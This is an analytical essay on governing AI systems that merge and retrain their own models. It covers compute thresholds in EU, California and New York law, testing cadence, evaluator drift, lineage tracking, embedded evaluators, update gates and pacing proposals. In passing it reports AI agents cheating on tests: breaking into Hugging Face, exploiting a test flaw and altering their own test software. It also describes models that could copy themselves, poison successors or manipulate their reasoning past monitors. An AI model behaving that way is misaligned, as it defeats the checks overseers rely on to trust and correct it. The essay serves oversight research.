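According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original New York law also covered models distilled from frontier models, and defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The amendment removed this provision, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Even the original wording might not have covered the student in the four-model system, because it would be the same size as the specialists distilled into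 it.

### Whether an internal merge triggers a duty

None of the three laws requires a developer to report a merge in itself, but some duties can still apply to the merged model.

| Law | What applies to an internal merge | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Continuous risk assessment, if the model is above $10^{25}$ FLOP and on the EU market | Whether a shared base counts once, and when internal use puts a model on the market |
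| California's SB 53 | Regular summaries of risks from internal use, for large developers of frontier models | Whether all the parents' compute counts |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar summaries, on a schedule the state has to accept | Whether all the parents' compute counts |

In the EU, a merge by the original developer does not create a new model, so existing duties continue through every round. A developer whose model is below the threshold must track its compute use. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will.

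A self-recombining system could cross the threshold gradually. Suppose it retrains on 100 billion tokens in each round, which takes $4.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. Leaving aside the specialists' original fine-tuning, it would pass $10^{25}$ FLOP in its 89th round, after about ten months at two rounds a week. With one billion tokens per round, it would take more than 80 years.

The EU's rules apply only once a model is on the EU market, but the Commission counts internal use as meeting that condition if it is essential to providing a product or service to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. A company that used the four-model system to run a battery-testing service for European customers would probably be covered. It is less clear whether the rules would cover a company that used the system only to develop its next AI model, and the Commission's guidelines give no such example. Since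 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California and New York require developers to publish a report before deploying a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Deploying means making the model available to others, so an internal merge does not require a report. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must also describe how they decide when a modification is substantial, which leaves them considerable freedom to decide which merges count.

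Those developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer specify a different schedule, while New York requires its regulator's agreement. A system that completed two rounds a week could produce 26 versions in three months. The four-model system would use less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, so neither state's rules would apply to it.

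### When another company does the merging

A different EU rule applies when a company modifies somebody else's model. The Commission expects that company to take on a developer's duties only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk. As a guide, the modification should take more than a third of the original training compute. For the example's base model, that is $2.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or 15,000 times as much as the search through 1,000 merges. (If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the guide becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold.)

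This rule is hard to apply when a company merges independently trained models. If a company downloads two models that each took $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train and merges the second into the first, it does almost no computation itself. But if the second model's training counts as part of the modification, the modification took as much compute as training the original model. The guidelines don't specify which figure to compare with the one-third limit.

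SB 53 seems to exclude the company in this example. It defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to train a frontier model. A company that only merges other people's models uses very little compute.

### The case for a compute threshold

A compute threshold can still work as a first filter. It excludes most developers without testing their models, and developers near it know in advance that they may have new duties. In the EU, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is only presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and its developer can argue that it doesn't. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

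The Commission could designate a merged model that turned out to be unexpectedly capable. But developers currently have to notify the Commission only if a model meets a compute threshold. It would have to learn about a model below the thresholds some other way, which would be much easier for a popular chatbot than for a system used inside one company.

The weakness also matters less if merging produces only modest gains, as most of the published evidence suggests. Pretraining compute should still help predict how capable a merged model is, since larger base models produce better merged models. Any compute used for retraining also counts under these laws.

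General progress in training methods may weaken a fixed threshold faster than merging does. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then in about five months a capability that takes $10^{25}$ FLOP today would take only $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the amount used to train the example's base model. The Commission can adjust the threshold to account for better algorithms, but it would have to keep doing so.

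### Other possible triggers

Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. In judging alternatives, it has to consider whether developers could tell before training that the law would cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders could verify the result.

A trigger based on capabilities would be the most direct measure of what regulators care about. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research service, discusses comparing a model before and after modification. Regulators could compare its scores across different abilities or its answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers could reveal changes that an average score hides, such as new correct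 answers cancelled out by new mistakes.

The drawback is that nobody knows the result until the merged model exists and somebody has tested it. Also, if the law required a report after a gain of five points over the previous version, a system that gained one point per round could gain 50 points without triggering a report. Comparing each version with the last one that regulators assessed would avoid this.

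A threshold based on the developer's spending or revenue would be harder to avoid by merging models. New York's original law covered companies that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total, Cooley reports. The revenue test that replaced the spending test works alongside the compute threshold, so a very large company has no duties under the Act unless it develops a frontier model. A law based only on company size would cover many harmless models and miss a small firm that merged powerful models released by others. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and require further legislation.

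Regulators could instead count compute over a model's whole lineage:

$$C_{\text{lineage}} = \sum_{r \in R} c_r$$

Here $R$ is the set of separate training runs behind the model and $c_r$ is the compute used in run $r$. A shared base counts once, however many parents descend from it. The EU's rules already come close to this when one company does all the work, but some compute can go uncounted when a model passes between companies. Suppose two companies in turn each add $1.9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training to the example's base model. The total reaches $1.01 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, but neither company has used more than a third of the original compute, so under the Commission's guide neither takes on a developer's duties.

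A lineage count would need reliable records from every company involved and a rule for which teacher models to count in distillation. Counting every teacher would be almost impossible, because text from the internet now contains the output of many models. The total would never fall, even if later merges removed nearly everything an ancestor had contributed. A thousand merges would still add a negligible amount, less than $10^{15}$ FLOP, no matter how much they improved the model.

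## Testing and recording a system that keeps changing

A safety test result describes the version of the model that was tested. The four-model system can adopt two new versions a week, so a result from the start of January could be 26 versions out of date by the end of March. Some of those versions might run only inside the company, where customers and regulators wouldn't see them.

### How often developers test

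Leading AI developers set their own testing schedules in published safety frameworks. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models' dangers and the precautions it takes. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which describes the February version, these reports appear every three to six months.

Outside review takes longer. Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July, and METR published its review of the section on automated research 16 weeks later, on 5 November. The four-model system would have adopted another 32 versions by then. Outside review is also rare. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy requires it only when Anthropic has significantly redacted the report and a model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar.

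OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, ties safeguards to two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model at the Critical level needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The framework also covers incremental updates and distilled models that show an unexpectedly large increase in capability. That could include a merged model, but OpenAI would have to test the model first to see whether its capabilities had increased that much.

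OpenAI promises in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to publish its findings with each frontier model release, but this does not help outsiders learn about a merge used only internally. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, extends risk assessment to some internal models, but only for the risk that they get around human oversight.

In its first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), Google DeepMind aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Illinois is taking a simpler approach, with annual audits from 2028.

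| Framework or law | When a new test, report or audit is due | New versions in between | Would a merge trigger one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every three to six months | 26 to 52 | Not under the regular schedule |
| OpenAI | With a frontier release, or when capabilities rise enough | No fixed number | Only if OpenAI releases it or notices a large gain |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 version | After sixfold growth in effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress | Up to about 26 | Not through the compute that merging uses |
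| Illinois, from 2028 | Every year | 104 | Not under an annual schedule |

These intervals better suit the pace at which developers produce major models today. The three unreleased Anthropic models that The Indian Express described finished training over about four months. The four-model system could adopt about 35 versions in that time.

Automated tests could keep up with the changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* says that OpenAI's framework provides for scalable testing as updates become more frequent. In the example, the tests take six hours, so the system could run them on every version. Experts could not investigate every version, because they spend weeks looking for failures that nobody had thought to test for.

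Testing just before release would come too late for some risks. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model in internal use might start an unauthorised copy of itself or poison its successor before release. The four-model system produces a successor every three or four days. Apollo adds that safety depends on a company's procedures as well as its models, for example whether its monitoring covers every place a model runs.

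### When the judge changes too

Frequent tests can still mislead if the standard changes between them. The evaluator in a self-improving system is often a model itself, and if the system retrains it, a better score could mean either that the system improved or that the evaluator became more lenient. Gong and colleagues call changes in the evaluator's criteria "evaluator drift".

Suppose a judge model in the four-model system reads laboratory plans and flags the unsafe ones. The system retrains the judge on plans it accepted in earlier rounds, so the judge becomes used to their flaws. The records show that it flagged 8% of the plans from version 10 and, after its retraining, 4% of the plans from version 30. The system seems to have become twice as safe. A developer who had saved both versions and both judges could check this by scoring every combination:

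| | Old judge | New judge |
|---|---|---|
| Version 10 | 8% | 3% |
| Version 30 | 10% | 4% |

According to both judges, version 30 is more dangerous than version 10, so the whole apparent improvement came from the change of judge. The table doesn't show which judge is more accurate, because the old one may have flagged many harmless plans. People would have to check a sample of the plans by hand to find out.

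Gong and colleagues propose measuring each change against a fixed outside reference:

$$\Delta r^{\star} = r(S_{t+1};\,J^{\star},E^{\star}) - r(S_t;\,J^{\star},E^{\star})$$

Here $r$ is the measured rate of one kind of harm, $S_t$ and $S_{t+1}$ are successive versions of the system, $J^{\star}$ is a fixed evaluator, and $E^{\star}$ is a fixed set of test conditions. With the old judge as the reference, the measured rate rises by 2 percentage points from version 10 to version 30.

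The reference should be separate from the evaluator used to choose updates. A system can learn the evaluator's quirks even if the evaluator never changes. For example, the Amazon system's internal score rose much faster in one round than its competition score. A separate reference can reveal this problem as well as drift.

A reference that never changes will eventually miss new kinds of failure. Gong and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that learns to alter its own testing software, which a test for bypassed permission checks would not detect. Developers therefore need to update the reference, and should then rescore saved versions so that the old and new results overlap.

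Rescoring also helps show when a fault began. If a new test shows in July that the current version leaks confidential recipes, the leak may have started last week or been there since January. Running the test on saved versions would narrow this down. A year's 104 versions, at 140 gigabytes each, would fit on one large hard drive.

Even with a good reference, a developer who compares each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. Suppose the share of unsafe plans rises by 0.1 percentage points per version, from 8% to 10% over 20 versions. With 1,000 test plans per version, chance alone could change the measured difference between any two versions by about 2.5 points in either direction, so even the full 2-point rise would not be clear. With 10,000 plans, the margin falls to about 0.8 points, which is small enough to reveal the full rise but not the change from one version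 to the next.

Gong and colleagues suggest running a frozen copy of the system on the same tasks as the changing one to find out whether the updates caused the decline. They also caution that using a different judge isn't enough to make a test independent, because two judges that learned from the same data may miss the same errors. A system may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

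### Tracing a fault through the family

When a test does find a fault, the developer needs to know which other models might have it. Gong and colleagues recommend keeping the lineage as a graph. Each point is a saved version of a model, or something else the system keeps, such as a dataset or a skill. Arrows show what came from what, and whether by merging, distillation or training. The graph provides three measures of how a fault spread:

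- Reach is the number of descendants it affected.
- Depth is the number of steps it travelled along the graph.
- Delay is how long it took for anyone to detect it.

Suppose the laboratory model learns from a mislabelled file to leave out a ventilation step when it handles a certain solvent. Five rounds later, a chemist notices the omission in a newer laboratory model. The developer looks up every descendant of the model that first learned the error and tests all but one.

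| Round | New model | Made from | Leaves out the step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Laboratory A | Old laboratory model, retrained on the bad file | Yes |
| 2 | Planning B | Old planning model merged with laboratory A | Yes |
| 3 | Programming C | Old programming model, distilled from planning B | No |
| 4 | Planning D | Planning B, retrained on new schedules | Yes |
| 5 | Mathematics E | Old mathematics model merged with programming C | Not tested |
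| 6 | Laboratory F | Laboratory A, retrained on new experiments | Yes |

The fault reached at least three of laboratory A's five descendants (B, D and F). The fault's depth is two, because it passed from A to B and then to D. The delay was five rounds, or about two and a half weeks. If mathematics E also has the fault, the reach is four and the depth is three. Gong and colleagues want records to separate untested models from those that passed, because counting E as clean could understate the damage.

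An arrow shows only how a fault could have spread. If the new schedules used to train planning model D contained the same mislabelled file, D could have learned the omission directly from them. The developer could check this by using those schedules to retrain the old planning model, which never had the fault.

Deleting laboratory A would not repair its descendants. The developer could restore the models from before round 1, but that would lose six rounds of improvement. Gong and colleagues favour quarantining the descendants that might be affected, retesting them, keeping useful abilities that are unaffected, and watching for the fault to return. In this case, programming C could stay in use while the developer tested mathematics E.

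After a few more merges, every model in the system would probably descend from laboratory A's model, so a graph showing only ancestry would no longer narrow the search much. If the developer also recorded the merging coefficients, it could start with the models that kept more of laboratory A's change. Two equal merges with clean models, for example, would leave only a quarter of that change. A model with a small share could still be unsafe, though, because narrow faults faded more slowly than broad ones in Zhou and Rodolà's experiments.

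Merges are easy to verify. Anyone who has the parents' weights and the exact recipe can repeat the arithmetic and check whether it produces the same model. Retraining is much harder to verify, because repeating it takes as much computation as the first time and may not give exactly the same weights.

### Finding a model's parents without a record

If the record is missing, an investigator can sometimes recover part of it from the weights. In the earlier two-weight example, the planning model's task vector was (1.0, -0.6), the laboratory model's was (0.2, 0.8), and the merged model differed from the base by (0.6, 0.1). The unknown coefficients $a$ and $b$ must satisfy

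$$1.0a + 0.2b = 0.6, \qquad -0.6a + 0.8b = 0.1$$

The only solution is $a = b = 0.5$, so the merge was a plain average. A real model would have 70 billion such equations for four unknown coefficients, so the answer would be much more reliable.

However, the investigator needs the base model and every parent. These simple equations do not describe methods such as TIES-Merging, which discards some changes, and further training moves the weights away from any exact solution. The investigator also cannot use the calculation to identify the teacher of a distilled model.

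Published tools mostly handle simpler questions. REEF (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares the internal activity of two models on the same inputs to tell whether one derives from the other. Its developers built it to detect unauthorised copies and report that it still works after merging. In the four-model system, it would probably show that all the models are related, because they share a base, but not which specialists went into a particular merge.

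*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) describes a method that reconstructs a family tree from the weights of a collection of models, including which models came first. But a tree gives each model only one parent, so it cannot properly represent a merge. A record made during each merge would be much more dependable than reconstructing the history afterwards.

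### What companies could report

Good internal records help outsiders only if companies share them. Companies could start by publishing the share of their research that they have automated and the computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, two of the figures that Sarma and colleagues found missing. IFP, a think tank in Washington, recommends that Congress require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated AI research. It also calls for incident reporting rules, whistleblower protections, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body.

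Both of the figures Sarma and colleagues want would reveal a large shift towards automated research, but they could miss a system that mostly recombines its models. Suppose the four-model system searches through 1,000 merges and retrains on one billion tokens in every round. This would take about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP over a year, less than 1% of the compute that went into its base model, so it would barely show in a large AI company's accounts.

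The figures also depend on what companies count. Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code by May 2026 but leading only about a quarter of its research in August, and a company could report either measure as the share of its work that is automated. Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional and now works at OpenAI, points out that much AI research uses inference compute, the compute used to run finished models. A report that covered only training would omit that compute.

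For a system that merges and retrains its own models, it would be more useful to know how many versions the company adopted, how many of those a person chose to adopt, and how the adopted versions scored against a fixed reference. Companies could share the sensitive details only with auditors or officials. Ball supports audits, disclosure of serious incidents, and placing outside evaluators in the largest companies, but opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI.

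### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company could see versions that it never releases. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Both companies then signed a White House accord that included a commitment to independent auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that this oversight is voluntary.

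Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says Anthropic cannot publish some safety-relevant information, such as information about compute and training, but can show it to evaluators who then publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings about risks, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public.

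METR still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. If Anthropic counted the way it combines specialist models as architecture, METR might be unable to see part of a merged model's lineage. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR so far.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for outside assessors in September, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations.

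| Assessor | Main task | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Sets its own priorities within that run |
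| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks, starting in early December |

METR's task comes closest to following a changing system, because METR can sample several checkpoints from a single run. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it cannot publish results about such models. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the committee might learn about a dangerous internal version, but the public would not hear about it from Transluce.

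Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. In HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

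#### Cost and independence

According to Bot Mutiny, METR's study of Anthropic took two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. The four-model system produces two versions a week, so studying each one at that scale would take 55 people working full time. Evaluators could instead run automated tests on every version and investigate a few in depth, but they would need a good way to choose which ones.

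Using AI to do more of the checking can make the results less reliable. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the outside investigators had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. The investigators acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, and one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, said that the agents' results often missed key details or were wrong.

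It is also unclear who should pay for evaluations. Transluce is accepting computing and other practical support from OpenAI for its pilot, but no money. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm and existing business partner, for evaluations. Tom's Guide cites an open letter from a group of evaluators who oppose significant business ties of this kind.

#### Secrecy and dependence on the company

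Redactions can prevent readers from checking an evaluator's conclusions, as happened with METR's report on Anthropic. That study was separate from the access Anthropic pledged in September, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a statement published by ETV Bharat. Under the new arrangement, Anthropic can still redact evidence, but METR may openly dispute the redactions. This is an improvement, though readers still have to trust either METR or Anthropic about the missing evidence.

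Evaluators would also need to hold back some of the questions in a fixed reference test and replace any that leak. If the questions entered the system's training data, later versions could score well without being any safer. Running the test on the company's computers makes such a leak more likely.

Even with good access, evaluators depend on the company's records and on staff who are willing to explain them. Apollo Research can publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of them said that former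 colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

The company could make its records harder to falsify by sending the evaluator a hash whenever the system adopted a version. A hash is a short code computed from the weights, and it would almost certainly change if any weight did. The evaluator could later use it to confirm that a saved version was the one the system had adopted, without having held the weights. The hash would not help the evaluator find a version that the company had never registered.

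## Proposals to limit what a system may change, and how fast

Tests and records can show that a new version is dangerous, but they don't stop a system from adopting it. Proposals to prevent this range from locking a single component to slowing the whole industry.

One risky merge in the four-model example helps compare these proposals. Suppose the system adds the planning and laboratory models' changes to the base at full strength. The merged model writes better schedules, so it passes the planning test and replaces the old planning model. It also refuses fewer dangerous requests, which the planning test doesn't measure.

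### Controls on each update

Gong and colleagues propose four controls on how a self-improving system accepts changes: modification boundaries, gating, independent approval and recovery.

A modification boundary defines which components the system may change and who can authorise those changes. In one example, a coding agent can propose new skills but can't alter its security tests or expand its own permissions. The four-model system might be free to merge and retrain its models but unable to edit the refusal tests or the software that installs new versions. The restricted components must not be able to override the boundary, so a rule saved in memory that the system can rewrite would give little protection.

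This boundary would not stop the risky merge, because the merge changes only weights that the system may change. A tighter boundary could forbid merging the laboratory model with any other, but the system could still give each model half of a dangerous project without changing any weights.

Gating keeps a candidate separate from the working system until it passes its tests. For example, the merged model could receive copies of real requests for a day while people kept using the old planning model's answers. This would catch the problem if some of the requests were dangerous, but not if they were all about scheduling. Gong and colleagues also recommend testing how a candidate interacts with other components, because a change that is safe alone may be risky in combination.

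A capable system may also attack the tests its changes must pass. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) describes an OpenAI agent asked to recreate a software package. The agent used a previously unknown flaw in the testing system to reach the original package, then submitted a copy and received a high score.

Independent approval separates the power to propose an update from the power to accept it. In the example, the company's computers might run only digitally signed models, with the signing key kept on a machine that the system can't reach. The system could then make any number of merged models but could not put them into use. Gong and colleagues want the strictest separation when an update changes the evaluator or the updating procedure. They would require approval from an authority that the update can't modify or replace.

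A second check helps most when it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose the system's own tests miss 50% of dangerous merges and a separate reviewer misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 10% of dangerous merges get past both ($0.5 \times 0.2$). If the tests also miss everything the reviewer misses, 20% get past both, and the tests catch nothing that the reviewer would have missed. A reviewer who sees only the planning scores would probably approve the risky merge.

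Recovery applies after a bad update gets through. The developer restores the old planning model from storage, quarantines any models descended from the merged one, and retests them. Restoring the weights takes minutes, but it can't undo what the merged model has already done, such as giving someone instructions for a toxic compound. Gong and colleagues also ask how a developer could know that a system has recovered. Even if it gets a good safety score, it may still have a fault that the current tests don't detect.

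Some existing systems use parts of this scheme. Recursa's rule against edits that caused new failures is a simple gate. The meta agent in Amazon's system worked under instructions people had fixed in advance. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced more isolated test environments, tighter internet restrictions and stronger controls on model weights, according to Kumari.

The four controls are principles, and nobody has shown that together they can keep a system safe through a long series of updates. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that most existing methods offer only partial evidence and control. It is an open question whether individually safe updates remain safe when models, memory, tools and evaluators change together. Gong and colleagues suggest matching the controls to how far an update's effects could spread, so a table of drying times saved to memory would need less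 scrutiny than a merged model that will become a parent of later versions.

### Weights that resist merging

Developers could also try to alter a model's weights so that the model works normally on its own but fails when someone merges it with another. This is possible because very different weights can compute the same function.

Take a unit that multiplies its input by an incoming weight, replaces any negative result with zero, and multiplies what is left by an outgoing weight. Suppose both weights are 1. If the developer changes the incoming weight to 10 and the outgoing weight to 0.1, the unit's output stays exactly the same. Averaging the altered unit with the original gives weights of 5.5 and 0.55, and

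$$5.5 \times 0.55 \approx 3.0$$

so for any positive input, the merged unit's output is three times too large. Across thousands of units, errors like this could ruin the merged model. Shuffling the order of the units would have a similar effect, for the same reason that independently trained networks are hard to merge.

This might discourage outsiders from merging a published model, but it would be a weak restraint on a system that recombines its own models. The four-model system has the base model, so it could compare the two sets of weights and reverse the scaling. Methods that match up the units of different networks could undo the shuffling. The system could also distill the altered model, which requires only the model's outputs, and those haven't changed.

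### Company thresholds and the promise to pause

Controls inside a system help only if a company is willing to use them. The largest developers have promised to take certain precautions once AI greatly speeds up their research, but they define that point differently and have changed some of their promises.

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic has reached its threshold of two years' progress in one. Rodriguez reports that the company said it had, but Hyperdimensional quotes an amended version of its stock market filing in which Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the definition. According to thezvi, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, after reading METR's study and Anthropic's policy, that the company seemed to have reached the threshold already. In November, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood, according to ETV Bharat.

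Anthropic's precautions for the threshold, better security and monitoring, would not block the risky merge, although monitoring might reveal it. An earlier version of the company's policy made a stronger promise, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped this in February 2026 and no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. One good argument for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little if a less careful one takes its place. But the promise no longer applies when competition is closest, which is also when a company has the strongest incentive to take risks.

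OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets a "Critical" level for self-improvement. A model reaches it if it can carry out AI research without people, or if it helps the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and that pace lasts for several months. OpenAI would then have to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met its Critical standard, which is a much stronger response than Anthropic's. However, several months is a long time to wait for confirmation, because the four-model system would keep adopting new versions in the meantime.

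#### Safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular next step. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a threshold lets the developer continue until a test shows danger.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out similar reasoning that month. According to Kumari, he believes that development should go only as fast as confidence in safety allows, and that no company has solved alignment (getting a model to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to scale indefinitely at full speed. Pachocki expects monitoring to limit the pace more and more, partly because models are getting better at manipulating the written reasoning that researchers read for warning signs. He thinks today's voluntary frameworks could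 eventually become mandatory standards that auditors, governments or international bodies help to enforce.

A merge needs no training run, so a rule tied to training runs might not cover a risky merge unless the retraining afterwards counted as one. Writing a full safety case for every version would also be difficult at two versions a week. The developer could instead write one case for the whole process, arguing that any version that passes the gates will be safe. That argument would need evidence about long series of updates, which Gong and colleagues say is still missing.

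### Limiting help with AI development

A company can also restrict what its models will help other people build. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Fable 5 would be less effective at work on frontier language models, such as writing the software for large training runs or designing AI chips. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that users would not be told when this happened. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

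The AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic had restricted the wrong people. He said the company had the best model and could increase its lead by using it for its own research while hindering everyone else's. He proposed that the company with the best model agree not to use it for frontier research, but give everyone else access to it. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing, and no company would gain a dangerous amount of power. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself, and said he was describing what companies should do if they claim to want one.

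Howard is right that Anthropic's rule would have concentrated power, but his alternative wouldn't necessarily stop the frontier from advancing. A company in second place could use the best model to overtake the leader. Howard's rule would then apply to the new leader, and a third company could do the same.

The limits were also secret, so if the developer of the four-model system had asked Claude to write some of its testing software, the limits could have made that software worse without the developer knowing. Willison notes that Anthropic retreated from the policy after researchers protested. The restriction would have done little to prevent a merge anyway, because merging takes only a few lines of code once the models exist.

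### Slowing the frontier

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement with 1,171 signatures by one count. They warned of a real risk that AI abilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and said that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down. The signatories included Pachocki and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing such tools before the government got involved.

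In September, Dario Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the growth of their models' abilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Policymakers had mixed reactions, White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*.

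#### The proposal of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law based on five principles and describes what Anthropic was already doing. The table compares the proposed law with Anthropic's existing practices, using details from Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the plan.

| Principle | Proposed law | Anthropic's related steps |
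|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Required whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use it internally | Publishes regular Risk Reports |
| Testing and audits | Government or licensed testers, with regulators able to block training, internal use or release | Has paused general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better |
| Outside evaluators | Employee-like access at every frontier company | Has begun working with embedded evaluators |
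| Speed limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend, before a much more capable model helps to develop the next | A wait of 14 days |
| Pacing | No training or deployment above certain capability levels without matching gains in safety | Has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks |

Both waiting periods allow a new model to do safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's wait could get longer over time. Amodei calls the company's measures experiments and doesn't present them as permanent commitments. He argues that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.

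If every new version had to wait before helping to make the next, the 14-day rule would cut the four-model system from more than 100 rounds a year to about 21. A 60-day wait would allow about six, and a 90-day wait about four.

These waiting rules might not apply to a system that merges and retrains its own models. Anthropic's wait covers models that advance the frontier, and the proposed law covers models that are much more capable than before. A system that improved slightly in each round could gain a lot without any single version triggering a wait. Both rules restrict using a model for research, and it is unclear whether merging its weights into a successor would count as research use. Even if it did, the previous version could keep working during the wait.

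Delaying pretraining would not directly affect a system that merges and retrains models it already has. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is likewise continuing inside Anthropic during the pretraining delay.

Two other principles would do more to stop the risky merge. A company would have to assess a new frontier model before using it internally, and regulators could forbid that use. This would work only if the law treated the merged model as new. Amodei also prefers limits on capability to limits on computing power, though he proposes no specific levels. Capability limits suit merging because it can change what a model does with almost no computation, but regulators would still have to test the merged model to know its capability. The law would apply only to frontier companies, so a small firm running the four-model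 system would probably be exempt.

#### Too weak, or too risky?

Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the 14-day wait is hopelessly short. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour doesn't make anyone safe. He supposes that rapid self-improvement would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of ability, in which case the waits would add at most 84 days. That might be useful if evaluators were ready to start on the first day, but it is very little time to solve a research problem.

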